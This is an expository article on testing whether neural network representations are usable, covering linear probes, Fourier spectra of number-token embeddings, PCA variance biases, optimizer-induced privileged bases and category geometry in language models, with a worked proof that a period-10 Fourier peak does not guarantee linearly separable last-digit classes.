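# Testing whether neural network representations are usable: probes, ablations, attribution and misleading structure

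## What a representation is and what it means to use one

At each stage of its computation, a neural network assigns its input a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is the input's *representation* at that stage. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often start by plotting or transforming these vectors and looking for patterns. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle in at least two language models. But the rest of the network may be unable to use a pattern that a person can see, and the pattern may only reflect how people write. To tell these cases apart, researchers train simple classifiers on the vectors, retrain networks on altered text, and change vectors in mid-computation to see whether the output changes accordingly.

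### Tokens, vectors and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* of a text. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a short string of digits. The model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's *embedding*, with values learned during training. The token "42" has the same embedding in a recipe and in a phone number. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 1,024 entries in each embedding.

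After that lookup the vectors change. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position in the text. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write the update as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the *hidden vector* at one position after layer ℓ. Attn(ℓ) comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other positions. MLP(ℓ) comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position alone. Halfway up the stack, the hidden vector for "42" depends on the text that came before it.

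A vector with 1,024 entries is a point in a space with 1,024 axes, and a *direction* is an arrow in that space. Multiplying the vector by the arrow entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product) gives how far along the arrow the point lies. The textbook example is gender in word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so one arrow leads from the male words to the female ones. Such analogies are less reliable than their fame suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of one analogy test and under 30% of a larger one, as Lee and colleagues recount.

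A *basis* is a complete set of axes for describing vectors. The network's default basis has one axis for each entry in the vector, but an analyst can choose another, just as a surveyor can measure along a street instead of due north. Rotating the axes doesn't move any points, but it changes their coordinates and therefore what a plot of those coordinates shows.

### How later layers read a vector

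*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a one-layer transformer. Its multilayer perceptron computes ReLU(W_in x) from an incoming vector x, then multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_out. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each row of W_in is a direction, so each neuron takes the dot product of x with one direction and passes on the result if it is positive. Attention modules also begin by multiplying vectors by matrices. At the end, another matrix turns the last hidden vector into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

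Larger models use other simple nonlinearities and usually rescale a vector before a later component uses it, but that component nearly always applies a linear map next. The next layer can therefore extract a property in one step if it lies along a direction, while extracting a property that depends on a complicated nonlinear combination of entries may take several layers.

This is a decent argument for using a linear classifier as a stand-in for the next layer, but it has known limits. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that most layer-to-layer transformations in language networks are nonlinear, so a linear readout does not faithfully copy what the next layer does. Lee and colleagues review theoretical results showing that concepts become directions, but these results cover only the last layer, where the readout is linear.

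### The running example: the numbers 0 to 999

Some tokenizers, including the one for Meta's Llama 3 models, give every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. A model with such a tokenizer has a separate embedding for each of these 1,000 numbers. The tokens for 37 and 47 are unrelated symbols, so nothing in them shows that both numbers end in 7. Can we still read a number's last digit from its embedding?

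A number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T form a *residue class* mod T. There are ten classes mod 10, each with a hundred numbers (one is 7, 17, 27 and so on), and two classes mod 2, the even and the odd numbers.

A common way to look for such classes is a Fourier spectrum over the number line. Take the first entry of each embedding and write the values in order, from the entry for 0 to the entry for 999. If the entry tends to be high for numbers ending in 0 and low for numbers ending in 5, the sequence rises and falls every ten steps. The Fourier transform measures how strongly the sequence matches a wave of each possible period. Fu and colleagues apply it to all entries at once:

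F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000, the sum runs over all n, and ν is the frequency in cycles per step. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency, summed over all 1,024 entries. A peak at ν = 0.1 means a pattern in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers. A repeating pattern may not be a single sine wave, so the total Fourier power at period T, written Φ_T, adds the power at 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T−1)/T. For T = 10, the sum also includes the waves of period 5 and period 2.

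To find out whether the last digit is readable, researchers train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts the residue class from the embedding. They measure its *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct answers on numbers not used in training. Fu and colleagues train on nine tenths of the numbers, test on the remaining tenth, and rotate until every number has been tested. Accuracy on the training numbers would be nearly useless here because, with only 1,000 embeddings of 1,024 entries each, a linear classifier can in general fit any labels, even random ones.

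Held-out accuracy still depends on how many classes there are, since guessing gets half the answers right mod 2 and a tenth of them mod 10. *Cohen's κ* removes that difference:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing gives a κ of 0, perfect classification gives 1, or 100%, and a probe that does worse than guessing gets a negative κ. One of Fu and colleagues' transformers reached κ = 85.4% for the last digit, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.854, or about 86.9%. The same accuracy at telling odd from even would give a κ of about 74%.

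For widely used models, the answer for the last digit is yes. Across eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, κ for the last digit was at least 99.4%. For the remainder mod 7, seven of the eight stayed near chance, while DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4%.

### Four claims that often run together

A peak at period 10 in a model's spectrum can suggest four claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the pattern is visible. The second is that the last digit is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind predicts it on new inputs. The third is that the network causally uses the digit, so that changing it inside the representation changes the output to match. The fourth is that the network learned the structure as a computation, rather than the structure being a regularity already in the data. Any of the first three claims can be true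 when the next is false.

Data can show a visible pattern even when there is nothing to decode, and this can happen without a neural network. Fu and colleagues represented each number by a single value, its frequency in the training text. The spectrum of these 1,000 values has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because writers favor round numbers, but a linear probe on the values predicts the last digit no better than guessing.

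A probe can decode a property from a network's representation even if the network doesn't use that property. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a vector with two parts, where one part contains the property and the later layers use only the other. A probe trained on the whole vector can decode the property, but erasing the property would not affect the later layers' computation.

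A probe can accurately recover a quantity that a network uses, yet find directions that barely affect the network's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it must track how probable each state is. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered those probabilities almost exactly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001 over every sequence of up to eight symbols. But moving the activation vector along the probe's directions barely changed the output. The network does use the probabilities, but along other directions, nearly at right angles (89.8°) to the probe's.

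A network can use a representation that it did not learn to compute. Suppose a network receives a number as three separate digits and has to answer "odd" or "even". It can pass the last digit along unchanged and base its answer on that. The digit can then be decoded from the hidden vector and causally affects the answer, but the network did nothing to produce it. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by counting a representation as learned only if no equally simple function could have recovered the property directly from the input.

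Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, on addition from random weights, and it reached 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text, froze them and randomized the other weights, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. Training on addition could not have shaped the frozen embeddings, so the other layers were using structure that came from predicting text. The experiment doesn't show how much of that structure took any computation to produce. Some of it seems to be in the text already. Fu and colleagues measured a κ of 29.3% for the last digit with word2vec embeddings, which reflect only which words occur near each other.

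The claims also aren't strictly ordered, because a network can depend on structure that is invisible in the basis an analyst chooses. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a small transformer to multiply numbers mod 113. In the usual Fourier basis, the spectrum of its embeddings is flat. After Nguyen reordered the numbers so that multiplication becomes addition, the spectrum of the same embeddings had four peaks. Nguyen infers from the weights and neuron activity that the network computes with those four frequencies, but did not run the deletion experiments that would settle the matter. Still, the network answers every held-out problem correctly, so the flat spectrum did not mean that structure was missing.

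### Usable by which reader?

Whether a representation is usable depends on what will use it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. By Claude Shannon's classical measure, an intercepted message carries a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but someone without the key can predict nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family of predictors in advance and count only the reduction in uncertainty that a member of that family can achieve. If the family is unrestricted, their measure equals Shannon's.

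The restriction matters because processing cannot add information about an input. A powerful enough probe can therefore decode from an early layer anything that a probe can decode from a later one. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A decoder could in principle identify the object a person is looking at from activity in the retina, even though the retina does not recognize objects.

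In work on number embeddings, the reader is usually a linear map, but sometimes it is a small network, such as the probe with 64 hidden units that Fu and colleagues ran as a check. Linear readers also differ from one another. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could recover a number's exact value from its embedding, using numbers the probes had never seen. One probe looked for a single direction along which the value increases, and rounded the result. Another compressed the embedding to 100 dimensions, compared it with sine and cosine waves evaluated at every integer, and picked the integer that matched best. Both only multiply the embedding by matrices, but the wave-based probe was nearly perfect on most models, while the single-direction probe consistently did worse.

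It matters most whether the model's own later layers can use a representation, and no probe is identical to those layers. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the embeddings of one model, OLMo 2 32B, hardly resemble waves, and their best probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Its later layers evidently get what they need from those embeddings, in a form the probe was not built to find.

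### How the spectrum became a standard diagnostic

The interest in Fourier spectra goes back to networks that do clock arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers mod 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They found that the embedding turns each number a into an angle, w·a, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and stores its sine and cosine. The later layers then combine the angles of a and b with the identity

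cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Each candidate answer c gets a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is right. One frequency leaves near misses with high scores, so the network adds up several, and only the correct answer gets the maximum from all of them.

The spectrum of the embedding had revealed this, with power at just six of 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also tested which frequencies the network used. Deleting any one of five frequencies from the logits badly damaged performance, while deleting everything except those five cut the error measure by 70%. The sixth frequency was visible in the embedding but played no significant part later on. For the other five, all four claims were true. The sines and cosines of the sum were linearly readable, the network depended on them, and a random sample of addition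 problems contains no writing habits to copy. People who first learned about spectra from this case had good reason to trust them.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to models trained on ordinary text. They found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and similar peaks in other pretrained models. They also had causal evidence, but it was about the layers' outputs, not the peaks in the embeddings. After fine-tuning on addition, the model's accuracy was 99.74%. It fell to 27.08% when they filtered the short-period waves out of every layer's output, and to 5.94% when they filtered out the long-period ones instead. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, read numbers digit by digit from hidden layers with probes that map each digit to a point on a circle. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, the probes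 made no errors on the validation set.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at period 10 in an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though a linear probe on its embeddings did no better than chance. By then such peaks had come to look like evidence that a model had learned something about decimal numbers. Capable models also differ in how much their numerical answers depend on the Fourier pattern that produces the peaks. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares this pattern with the directions that change a model's numerical answers when an experimenter swaps their values between inputs. The directions closest to the Fourier pattern account for most of that effect in Llama 3.1-8B but only a minority of it in Gemma 4-12B.

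## What neurons, principal components and spectra show

A hidden vector can have thousands of entries, so researchers have to reduce it before they can look at it. They usually record how single neurons respond, draw a scatter plot of the first few principal components or, for representations of numbers, compute a Fourier spectrum. Each method discards information that the later layers may depend on.

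### Single neurons

To study a neuron, researchers record its entry in the hidden vector over many inputs and look at which inputs make it large. If the entry is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, the neuron is *selective* for evenness. This method ignores how the entries vary together, which can matter a lot, as a simple rotation shows.

Suppose neuron 1 outputs 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, while neuron 2 outputs 1 for numbers 500 and above and −1 for smaller ones. Rotating every vector by 45° turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

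| Number | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 842 (even, large) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 42 (even, small) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 843 (odd, large) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| 43 (odd, small) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Before the rotation, we can tell whether a number is even from neuron 1 alone. After the rotation, each neuron responds as strongly to size as to evenness, so neither is enough on its own. For example, neuron 1 outputs 0 for both 842 and 43, and neuron 2 outputs 0 for both 42 and 843.

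But the rotation loses no information. Adding the two new outputs and dividing by √2 gives back a, the original output of neuron 1. More generally, a linear readout with weights w gives the same result on a vector x as the rotated weights Rw give on the rotated vector Rx, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for any rotation R. A linear probe trained after the rotation would do just as well as one trained before it, and the next layer would work just as well if its weights were rotated too.

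In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a single neuron in an image classifier shared recognizable features, but so did the images that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. Shared features are therefore weak evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that a neuron's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to how much deleting it hurt performance.

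Later work is more favorable to interpreting single neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to represent single concepts with single neurons. Random axes would almost never line up with concepts by chance, so something in the network or its training must make concepts line up with the neuron axes.

### Why networks favor some axes

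The rotation argument assumes that whatever reads the vector is linear. An activation function that acts on each entry separately breaks that assumption. For example, ReLU turns the original vector for 843, (−1, 1), into (0, 1). It turns the rotated vector, (−1.41, 0), into (0, 0), which leaves no nonzero entry to read.

Bird tested whether training responds to this asymmetry, using small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Their activation functions favored certain directions, which Bird could place anywhere. Bird swept a cone through the space of hidden vectors and counted how many fell inside it. After training, the count rose each time the cone passed a favored direction. The vectors did not cluster around the neuron axes when the favored directions were elsewhere. The layer studied had no activation function before it, so the clustering had to come from the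 learned weights.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared the usual tanh function, applied to each entry of a vector, with a version that shrinks the whole vector without changing its direction. Hidden vectors tended to form discrete groups only with the usual version. The networks were again small autoencoders, but the result suggests that some of the clusters seen in cluster plots generally may come from the activation function rather than the data.

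In a transformer, the vector that one layer passes to the next, called the *residual stream*, doesn't go through an elementwise activation function. *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams* points out that rotating this vector and all the weights along with it should leave the model's function unchanged, so individual coordinates should have no special meaning. Yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some coordinates stand out in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the optimizer that most language models use. They are confident that neither layer normalization, which rescales the vector, nor the limited precision of computer arithmetic is the cause.

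An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Gradient descent produces the same network as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves a similar invariance for the kernels of convolutional networks trained using gradient descent with momentum or two newer optimizers, Muon and Shampoo.

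If Adam causes the special coordinates, running it in rotated coordinates should make them disappear. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient, applies Adam's division and rotates the update back. The paper measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few coordinates take extreme values. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was close to 3 and the models performed as well as before. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found lower kurtosis with rotated versions of Adam and of a related optimizer, AdaFactor. A coordinate with much larger values than the others in a transformer may therefore be a side effect of the optimizer.

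The axes can also differ completely between two models that do the same job. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained transformers of 125 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds. After aligning two of them by their output directions, Oskin found that their internal frames for concepts were about 90° apart, as unrelated frames would be. Oskin could also choose a random basis before training and push the middle layers to adopt it without changing the quality of the model on downstream tests. A catalog of what each coordinate means in one model may therefore be useless for a model trained from another seed. Oskin cautions, however, that angles near 90° are easy to over-interpret in high-dimensional spaces.

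### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids arbitrary axes by using the data to choose the axes. After subtracting the average vector, it finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Rotating the data rotates the components too, so the plot stays the same. But a plot of the first two components of 1,024-entry vectors leaves out the other 1,022.

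A component with low variance can still affect a network's outputs, because variance depends on scale. Low variance, the usual reason for leaving components out, is therefore not enough to justify it. If we divided all the values along one direction by ten and multiplied the weights applied to that direction by ten, the outputs wouldn't change, but the variance along that direction would fall to a hundredth, and the direction might drop out of the plot.

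Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that ordinary training produces imbalances of this kind. They gave a four-layer network 32 binary inputs and trained it to predict two features, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the sum of four other inputs mod 2, so flipping any of the four flips the answer. The remaining inputs were noise. By the end of training, the network predicted both features correctly on every held-out example.

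They then looked at the layer just before the outputs and measured how much of its variance each feature explained:

R² = 1 − E‖Wf − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²

Here φ is the hidden vector minus its average, f is the value of the feature, W is the best linear map from the feature to the vector, and E is the average over inputs. R² measures how well the feature predicts the vector, while a probe predicts the feature from the vector, so a feature can have a tiny R² and still be perfectly decodable. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

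A plot of the first two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the hard feature scattered through both. Someone who saw only this plot would wrongly conclude that the network computes just the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they restored at least four components. Adding more easy features to the training task pushed the hard one into still later components.

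The hard feature affected the network's answers despite its low variance. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden vectors with and without it, and added multiples of that difference to the hidden vectors. They could flip the network's answer for either feature on every input, and the answer for the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change, as one would expect if the vectors for its two values lie closer together.

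The easy feature accounts for more variance than the hard one partly because the network learns it first. Training on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. The gap also arises because a network can compute a complicated function through many intermediate patterns, and measuring only the variance explained by the function's final value misses some of them. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap vanished.

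Features present in only 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence tended to account for more variance.

There are exceptions to this pattern, so variance doesn't reliably measure a feature's difficulty either. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, gave slightly more variance to the hard feature. In images of single objects, ResNets, a common kind of vision network, gave more variance to shape than to color, though they learned color faster.

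The same bias distorts *representational similarity analysis*, which researchers use to compare systems whose neurons don't correspond, such as a network and a brain. For each system, they compute the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs, and then correlate the two sets of distances. Rotation doesn't affect these distances, but high-variance features dominate them. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed hard features even looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Measuring similarity by angle instead of distance gave similar results.

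Ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight wouldn't help, because the display would then show mostly noise. The small network has only two outputs, so, as Lampinen and colleagues note, all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer have no effect on its answers.

### Fourier spectra

A spectrum of number embeddings uses the order of the numbers, which neuron plots and PCA plots ignore. It sums power over all entries, so rotating the embeddings doesn't change it. A regular pattern can also stand out when its variance is small, because its power falls on a few frequencies while irregular variation spreads over all of them. These two properties make a spectrum better than a neuron plot or a PCA plot for finding repetition.

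A power spectrum doesn't show which numbers produce the repetition. The power at each frequency depends only on the dot products between pairs of embeddings, pooled across all pairs of numbers the same distance apart. A peak at period 10 means that numbers ten, twenty or thirty apart have similar embeddings on average over the full range of numbers.

A spectrum can have all the peaks expected of a last-digit representation even when the embeddings only distinguish multiples of ten from other numbers. If each embedding has a single entry, which is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for everything else, the spectrum has equally tall peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and nothing between them. The numbers ending in 1 to 9 all have the same embedding, so a classifier can get the last digit right for at most a fifth of the numbers (a κ of 11%), by recognizing the zeros and guessing one other digit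 for the rest. Real text favors round numbers, so a similar pattern could plausibly occur in practice. Even when all ten digits contribute to a peak, the peak doesn't show how widely the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit scatter.

A spectrum also depends on how the analyst orders the inputs and which frequencies the transform covers. Nguyen's network for multiplication mod 113 had a flat spectrum until Nguyen reordered the numbers. A standard Fourier transform of 1,000 values covers only frequencies that are multiples of 1/1,000, which include 1/10 but not 1/7. A pattern of period 7 would therefore spread across neighboring frequencies and look weaker than an equally strong pattern of period 10.

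### Shapes that appear in random data

Sometimes a plot shows a striking shape that almost any data would produce. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the *unembedding* vectors of Google's Gemma-2B. The model has one such vector per token and uses them to compute its logits. They took categories from WordNet, a database that files "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal", and estimated a vector for each category from the words in it.

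They reported two geometric patterns. The vectors for sibling categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Each step down the hierarchy, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is perpendicular to the vector for the broader category. Before measuring angles, they *whitened* the space, stretching it so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

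In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five made-up categories, each containing roughly a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same polytopes and near-right angles. They also found this geometry for the real animal categories after replacing Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A handful of category vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions will practically never be such an exception, which explains the polytopes.

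The right angles have two sources. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 here, so most pairs are within a degree or two of perpendicular. Whitening brings vectors even closer to perpendicular.

The second source is that a subcategory contains some of the same words as its parent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with invented words. Suppose three tokens have perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1. Call all three tokens "bleggs", and call the first one alone a "lant". With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the blegg vector is B = (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Then

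B·(a − B) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the made-up hierarchy has its right angle.

Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and a revised version of the paper added them. In one, Park and colleagues paired each category with a randomly chosen parent, and the right angles disappeared, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. In another, they shuffled the vectors among the words, which destroys meaning but keeps each subcategory inside its parent. The right angles remained, as expected from the blegg example. Finally, they estimated each category from its own random sample of 70% of its words, so that a subcategory's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. Only the real vectors then kept their right angles.

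Park also disputed the critics' claim that "joy" and "sadness" are perpendicular. The critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, whereas perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0.

After this exchange, the right angles between real categories and their parents look like a genuine regularity. The case for the polytopes is weaker. Park argued that the paper's contribution was to define category vectors with a meaningful length, and that polytopes follow naturally from these vectors. But if random categories also form polytopes, finding one is no evidence about what a model has learned. Finding that words left out of the estimation land near the right corner would be more informative. Park and colleagues have evidence of this kind. Held-out words scored close to the predicted value along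 their category's vector, and near zero with shuffled vectors.

A pattern that survives every shuffle can still come from simple word statistics. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduced the near-right angles with vectors built only from a curve fitted to how often related words appear together.

### What the displays are good for

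Unlike a linear probe, a plot of neuron activations, principal components or a spectrum doesn't need labels for the property it might reveal, so researchers can use it to find properties they hadn't thought to test for. If Nanda and colleagues had only used methods that need labels, they would have had to think of the clock-arithmetic algorithm before they could test for it.

The search for unexpected structure can be partly automated. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The method groups directions that are active together, then examines the shape of the space each group spans. It found several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. Individual directions cover only parts of such a curve. In one temperature example, a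 direction for cold weather covers one end and a direction for extreme heat covers the other, and the continuous scale is visible only in the whole group.

The toy experiments also give reasons to keep using displays. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy feature, which any PCA plot reveals, does drive one of the network's outputs. The network trained on both tasks looks like the easy-task networks because they share a computation. High variance can also affect later learning. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the old representations, with both features strongly predicting the label, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

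These displays can leave out important features. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the features that are easiest to see and neglect others that matter just as much. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate values determine the result, but plotting them would not reveal what they stand for. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks are usually far easier to interpret, but it proves that a system can compute with quantities that none of these displays would show.

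Causal experiments don't automatically fix this, because researchers usually choose what to change based on what a display has already shown them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterizing a system's behavior as completely as possible. In their small network, someone who had found only the easy feature could vary it and see that the second output never changed. That would be reason enough to keep looking.

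## Why a Fourier peak does not make classes separable

A Fourier peak at period 10 shows that the ten last-digit classes have different average embeddings. A linear probe can tell the classes apart only if their members also stay close enough to those averages. Fu and colleagues prove that the power at period 10 can be arbitrarily large while the classes overlap almost completely, and they trained an LSTM whose embeddings seem to have this problem. They also argue that a linear probe can't beat chance if there is no power at period 10. That is true of the kind of probe they used, but not of linear classifiers in general.

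### What the power at period 10 measures

Let μ_r be the average embedding of the numbers that end in r, and μ the average over all the numbers. Fu and colleagues describe how the classes are spread with two matrices, which they define for any period T that divides the number of embeddings N:

S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_(n in class r) (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

The matrices S_B and S_W are the *between-class scatter* and the *within-class scatter*. For a unit vector v, vᵀS_B v is the variance of the class averages along v, and vᵀS_W v is the average squared distance along v between a number and the average of its own class. The trace (Tr) of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total spread over all directions.

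The total between-class scatter is the Fourier power at period T divided by N:

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

To see why, take a wave that goes through a whole number of cycles every T steps. With T = 10, it has the same value at 7, 17, 27 and every other number ending in 7. The sum over all numbers in the Fourier transform therefore reduces to a sum over classes. The embeddings in class r add up to (N/T)μ_r, so

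F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σ_r μ_r · exp(−2πiℓr/T)

The right-hand side is itself a Fourier transform, taken over the T class averages instead of the N embeddings. Fourier transforms preserve total squared length up to a constant factor (Parseval's theorem), which gives

Σ_(ℓ=0 to T−1) ‖F(ℓ/T)‖² = (N/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r‖²

The term for ℓ = 0 equals N‖μ‖², and Φ_T leaves it out. Subtracting it from the right-hand side leaves N times the average squared distance between the class averages and μ, which is N·Tr(S_B). (One remark in the paper prints this identity upside down, as Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N, but the paper's proof has it the right way round.)

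So Φ_10 depends only on the ten class averages, although it is computed from 1,000 embeddings. The rest of the spectrum measures the scatter around those averages. Fu and colleagues show that the total within-class scatter, Tr(S_W), is the power at all frequencies that aren't multiples of 1/T, again divided by N. But a linear probe depends on the directions of the scatter, which the spectrum can't show because it adds up the power over all entries of the embedding.

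The theorem shows that a large Φ_T is not sufficient for linear separability. For any T of at least 2, any power C and any margin ε above zero, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier gets more than a fraction 1/T + ε of the numbers right. The theorem also shows that a nonzero Φ_T is necessary, because if Φ_T = 0, then S_B = 0 and no linear probe can beat chance.

### Ten classes on one line

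To prove insufficiency, Fu and colleagues give each number a single value instead of a long vector. For last digits, it is

e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋

where ⌊n/10⌋ is the number with its last digit removed. The value for 437 is 7A + 43B. The A term pulls the classes apart, and the B term spreads out the members of each class.

Let A be 5 and let n run from 0 to 999. Every class contains each value of ⌊n/10⌋ from 0 to 99 exactly once, so the B term moves all ten class averages by the same amount. For any B, the averages of consecutive classes are therefore 5 apart, Tr(S_B) is 206.25, and Φ_10 is 206,250.

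If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 2.97, those ending in 1 lie between 5 and 7.97, and so on. The classes don't overlap, and a linear classifier can classify every number correctly.

If B is 50, the embeddings lie on the line in counting order, so the last digits repeat from 0 to 9. A linear classifier gives each class a score of the form w·x + b and picks the class with the highest score. Along the line, each score is a linear function of position, so each class has the highest score on at most one unbroken stretch. The classifier therefore splits the numbers into at most ten stretches and predicts a single digit for each. A stretch of L consecutive numbers contains any given last digit at most (L + 9)/10 times. For 1,000 numbers, the classifier can get at most (1,000 + 90)/10 = 109 right, an accuracy of 10.9%. For 10,000 numbers, the maximum accuracy is 10.09%.

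This proves the theorem, but it isn't a good example of a misleading peak. With A = 5 and B = 50, e(n) is 5n, so the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, and their spectrum is a smooth curve with no peak at period 10. Φ_10 is large only because a steadily rising sequence has some power at every frequency.

In this construction, the power at period 10 is about (50/B)² times the power at neighboring frequencies. The proof requires B to be greater than 45, which keeps this ratio below 1.24. Fu and colleagues define a Fourier spike as a visible peak relative to neighboring frequencies, and a ratio of 1.24 hardly meets that definition. Their figure uses B = 31, which gives a somewhat clearer peak but violates the proof's condition.

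If B is reduced to 5, the value of a two-digit number is five times the sum of its digits, so 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82 and 91 all have the value 50, as does 100. These ten numbers have identical embeddings but ten different last digits. The 1,000 numbers share 109 distinct values, and numbers with the same value always have different last digits. Any classifier, linear or not, can therefore get the last digit right for at most one number per value, or 109 in all. Yet the power at period 10 is still 100 times the power at neighboring frequencies.

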